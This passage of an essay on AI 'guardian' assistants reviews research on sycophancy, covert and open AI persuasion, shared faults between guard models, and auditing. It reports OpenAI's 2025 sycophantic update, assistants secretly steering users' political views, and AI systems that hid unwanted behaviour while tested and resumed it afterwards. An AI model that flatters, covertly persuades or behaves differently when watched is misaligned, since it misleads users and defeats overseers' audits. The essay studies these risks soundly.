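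Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but the people they talked to could hardly tell. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had made things up (0.05). Errors also add up, as they do in Forethought's provenance tracing. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, a message with 12 claims has a 54 per cent chance of being error-free, and one with 37 claims has 15 per cent. A guardian should therefore keep its warnings short, so that users have less to check.

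Access to the user's situation is the other bottleneck. Abby's guardian learned something from her glucose meter that she had not noticed about her own body. An assistant that gives advice about a quarrel usually hears only the side of the user, who wants to be right. An assistant used for months has more to go on, but its maker holds that history. For the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant and asked participants who already used AI to have their old assistant write a "handoff document" for the new one. Szolovits had a similar problem with hospital records in 1995.

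### One model on both sides

A circuit breaker works on different principles from the appliances it protects, and Turchin's AI police would have been narrow programs that searched for general AI. Because the guards differed in kind from the systems they monitored, nobody had to ask whether both might have the same faults.

The same language model can assist a user or manipulate them, depending on its instructions. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, found that many leading models would try to talk a simulated user into harmful beliefs or acts when told to. Velez and colleagues used the same two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, for their ordinary assistants and for assistants that secretly argued against their users' views. They also had a smaller Claude model judge whether the secret arguments sounded forced.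 If a forced one came in the closing paragraph, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. Guard models screen text in much the same way, but here the screening made the manipulation harder to notice.

Shared faults weaken the case for a second opinion. If two models each miss a share *m* of dangers, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

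*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two models each miss 10 per cent of cases and their misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of cases get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5 per cent, and with perfect correlation the second model adds nothing.

At least one fault, sycophancy, is common across the industry. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. The average model leaned towards whatever the user was already inclined to do, about as much as the assistant in their own experiment did. A user who checks a flattering answer with another company's assistant may therefore be flattered again.

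A guardian can still be useful when it is related to the model it guards against. In the warden experiment, the adviser and the warden were both versions of Google's Gemini, but the warden protected many participants. It had a different job and had not received the adviser's instructions. Giving the guardian a different task and different information may therefore matter as much as using a different company's model.

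### A guardian that understands arguments can lose them

A guardian built on a language model reads the same text as its user, so that text can mislead them both. Circuit breakers and Weld and Etzioni's planner don't have this weakness, because argument can't persuade them.

A user who keeps objecting can also get a guardian to back down. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites research in which models gave up correct answers under pressure, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test of how quickly a model changes its position when a user keeps pushing. A scam victim who insists that the caller really is from her bank would put the same pressure on her guardian.

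A guardian that nobody could persuade would be worse, because people could not correct its mistakes. That is why Goertzel wanted his Nanny to stay open to suggestions. One solution is to have the model judge and a simpler program enforce. The 20-minute delay that Dana chose in January could be an ordinary timer, which she could change in her settings but not by arguing with the model at midnight. Buterin's assistant already works like this when it writes to other people.

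### How training gives a guardian a slant

The Etzionis assumed that an AI guardian would have no interests of its own. A language model may have none either, but its training rewards some answers over others, based on what its maker measures.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that unintentionally made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

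OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simplified version with two signals shows how a small change can have a large effect. Suppose training favours the reply with the higher score, where

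score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

An honest reply rates 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one rates 0.6 and 0.9. If *w*, the weight on approval, is 0.4, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.72. If *w* rises to 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, so the model learns to flatter people even though nobody told it to.

The usual checks did not prevent the release. The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' verdict. This is a serious problem for guardians, because users' approval is the easiest evidence to collect and a flattering guardian would win it.

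#### Later measurements of flattery

The problem continued after the withdrawal. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), summarises a study of 11 models that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in Science in March 2026. When people described something they had done and asked for advice, other humans took their side 39 per cent of the time. By Lee's reading, the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The researchers also used about 2,000 stories from an online forum whose members had mostly judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

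The same researchers ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more certain they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison group talked to an AI instructed not to flatter, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better without any AI.

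Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included people who had no AI, and its result is more reassuring. They gave 1,500 participants a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. The assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who used the assistant ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed 249 researchers beforehand, and 82 per cent expected the assistant to drive people further apart.

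One explanation is that regular users expect the slant and allow for it, while the assistant still mentions facts and counterarguments they had overlooked. Less frequent AI users moved less towards the other side, which fits this explanation.

This helps more with ordinary advice than with guarding. A user can discount an assistant's praise but can't adjust for a warning she never receives, and an assistant that tends to agree is least likely to object when she is making a mistake. Economic decisions may also be easier cases than a quarrel with a friend, where the user has more to lose by being wrong.

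#### What companies gain

Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign that competition is making assistants more flattering. Newer models were no more flattering than older ones, and participants found an extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. In OpenAI's 2025 trial, by contrast, users liked the more agreeable model. The two results are compatible if people like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. A company would then have a reason to make its assistant as agreeable as users enjoy but no more, and that level may still be too agreeable for a guardian.

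Other incentives are harder to reconcile with a guardian's job. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, warned that advertising might fund trusted assistants as it funds search engines. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 27 per cent of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a shopping assistant only listed such products first. When the assistant actively promoted them, 56 per cent did, even though the products were labelled "Sponsored" and the researchers had told the shoppers to expect promotion. This result supports Aguirre and colleagues' doubt that disclosure would be enough.

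A company can also profit from an assistant that people find hard to leave. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, described a month-long trial with 3,500 people. The researchers varied how much each AI encouraged its user to treat it as a social partner. Over the month, participants wanted to spend more time with the AI but enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations lifted their mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit. A developer who measured only how people felt after each chat would have judged the product a success.

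### From rare guardians to a billion users

Goertzel imagined one Nanny for the whole planet, and Dickson thought that only rich people could afford a full personal sidekick.

According to Conlon and Schwardmann, ChatGPT had 1 billion weekly users by 2026, and several rivals had hundreds of millions. Building an assistant has also become much easier. Velez and two other political scientists ran one with web search, voice and file uploads for more than 3,000 people.

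However, most of these assistants wait for a question, and people do not ask about everything that might harm them. According to Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, which Velez and colleagues cite, elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, and about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. An assistant that corrected political falsehoods only when its user raised the subject would rarely have the chance. Constant monitoring would catch more, but it can still be expensive, judging by Forethought's estimates.

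The spread of assistants has also brought back the single point of failure that worried the Foresight Institute. A billion people now rely on ChatGPT, and one company can change it in two days, as OpenAI did in April 2025. An error in its training can reach all of its users at once, though its mistakes are far less dangerous than the Nanny's would be because ChatGPT can't seize anyone's car or laboratory.

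### When the threat is the assistant itself

Abby's guardian and Harari's sidekick were both based on the assumption that the danger would come from outside the guardian. Kokotajlo and others had questioned this assumption by 2021, and researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere later examined it in detail.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) described four parties whose interests can conflict: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. It defined an assistant as misaligned if it favours one of these too much at another's expense. The user can lose out to the AI's own goals, the developer's or society's. For example, a fitness app's AI that is rewarded for keeping people engaged might play on a user's worries about her body until she injures herself. An assistant can also favour its user too much by helping her to harm others, so Gabriel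 and colleagues wanted assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal".

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gave three reasons why conversation with an AI poses a new kind of risk. The AI can adjust its approach to each reply, it can shift someone's views in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what it writes. Jones and Bergen also thought it possible that little would change, because advertisers and politicians had long been refining persuasion and AI messages from opposing sides might cancel out.

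#### How persuasive current models are

Large experiments have since shown that AI can persuade people when it has their attention. The biggest, published in 2025, tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people in Britain. The AI Security Institute's summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, says the experiment covered more than 700 political issues. According to Gausen, leading models changed people's views by 12 to 16 percentage points. Certain kinds of extra training made small, freely available models just as persuasive, so an attacker may not need the best model, whatever the gap between open and closed systems. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* also concluded that training and prompting mattered more than a model's size or its ability to tailor arguments to the individual. Harari's fear that a machine would exploit each person's secret weaknesses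 therefore looks less urgent than the danger of a machine with a great many arguments.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reported two experiments with 19,145 participants, in which AI was more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared AI with skilled human debaters in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters studied what the AI would have said in their place, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

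The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A guardian could similarly condense a persuader's long messages or slow them down, but its user would still face the equivalent of an elite debater.

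The models also persuaded people to donate money. Professional fundraisers and an AI each asked participants to donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. But the effects of AI persuasion faded in the policy experiments, where a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later.

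#### Quiet persuasion by an everyday assistant

In all these experiments, somebody had arranged for the persuasive conversation to happen. Velez and colleagues tested something closer to Rushing's fear, an assistant that people already use and that quietly works against their views. It went like this:

1. For four weeks, American voters used the new assistant for everyday tasks and got used to it.
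2. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per session.
3. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

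Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation, which moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed about 21 votes in 100 and the secret campaign about one, too small an effect to distinguish from chance.

Part of the problem was that the assistant had few opportunities to raise the subject. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40 per cent of the secretly targeted users never saw it mentioned. Those who did changed their views only slightly more, perhaps because a sentence or two in passing is much weaker than a proper argument. Users in this group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not report trusting it less.

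This is good evidence that a company could not easily steer an election by slipping remarks into conversations about recipes, but weaker evidence about an assistant that slants its answers to questions people ask. Earlier in the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a one-sided positive view of it. That moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The researchers also changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade. Rushing's politician faced an AI that had influenced his other sources as well.

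Assistants are therefore most dangerous on the subjects that people bring to them, such as money, health and quarrels, which are also the subjects on which a guardian would be most useful. The older assumption that threats come from outside the guardian still holds for much of what guardians do, such as warning about scammers, viruses and low blood sugar. A phone that warns about a fake bank official, for example, does not have to check whether it is itself the source of the threat.

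### Two questions that have not changed

Some of the difficulties in the 1994 plan have little to do with the technology. The MIT researchers had to decide who would check the guardian's advice and when it could go against the patient's wishes. They decided that doctors would approve the advice during trials, and that an alarm would call other people only if Abby didn't respond. Anyone building a guardian on a language model has to make both decisions again.

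#### Who checks the guardian

Language models have improved, but it is still unsettled who should check them. OpenAI checked its own product in April 2025 and missed the problem. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits, because secret persuasion has to appear in what an assistant writes. Their assistant raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the targeted group's conversations. An auditor who held 100 similar conversations with it would have about a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one mention. But the auditor would have to know which subject to look for, and an honest assistant sometimes mentions basic income too. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after an update would help with both problems.

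An AI system can behave well only while it is being audited, a problem doctors did not have when they supervised Abby's software. Gabriel and colleagues cite AI systems that detected when they were being tested, stopped their unwanted behaviour and resumed it afterwards. An auditor would therefore need test conversations that look like everyday use, but real users' conversations are private.

#### When the guardian may override its user

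Gabriel and colleagues proposed that an aligned assistant should benefit users when they ask and in the way they expect. This is sensible for an assistant, but it rules out much of what makes a guardian useful, since a guardian acts without being asked. Users can permit some of these actions in advance. Gabriel and colleagues thought an assistant might legitimately hold people to commitments they had made for the sake of long-term goals, which would include Dana's delay. Abby's case is harder, because she never chose the settings that sent her readings to her parents.

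In an emergency, the decision has a simple form. Let *p* be the probability that Abby has lost consciousness, *H* the harm of failing to call for help and *C* the harm of a needless call. The guardian should call when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a missed emergency is 1,000 times as bad as a needless call, the guardian should call whenever *p* is above about 0.1 per cent. A language model with access to Abby's glucose readings, movements and recent messages could estimate *p* far better than the 1994 program. But it can't find *H* and *C* in the data, because they depend on how much Abby's safety is worth compared with her privacy and independence. She and her parents may well disagree about that, and someone still has to decide whose answer the guardian will use.
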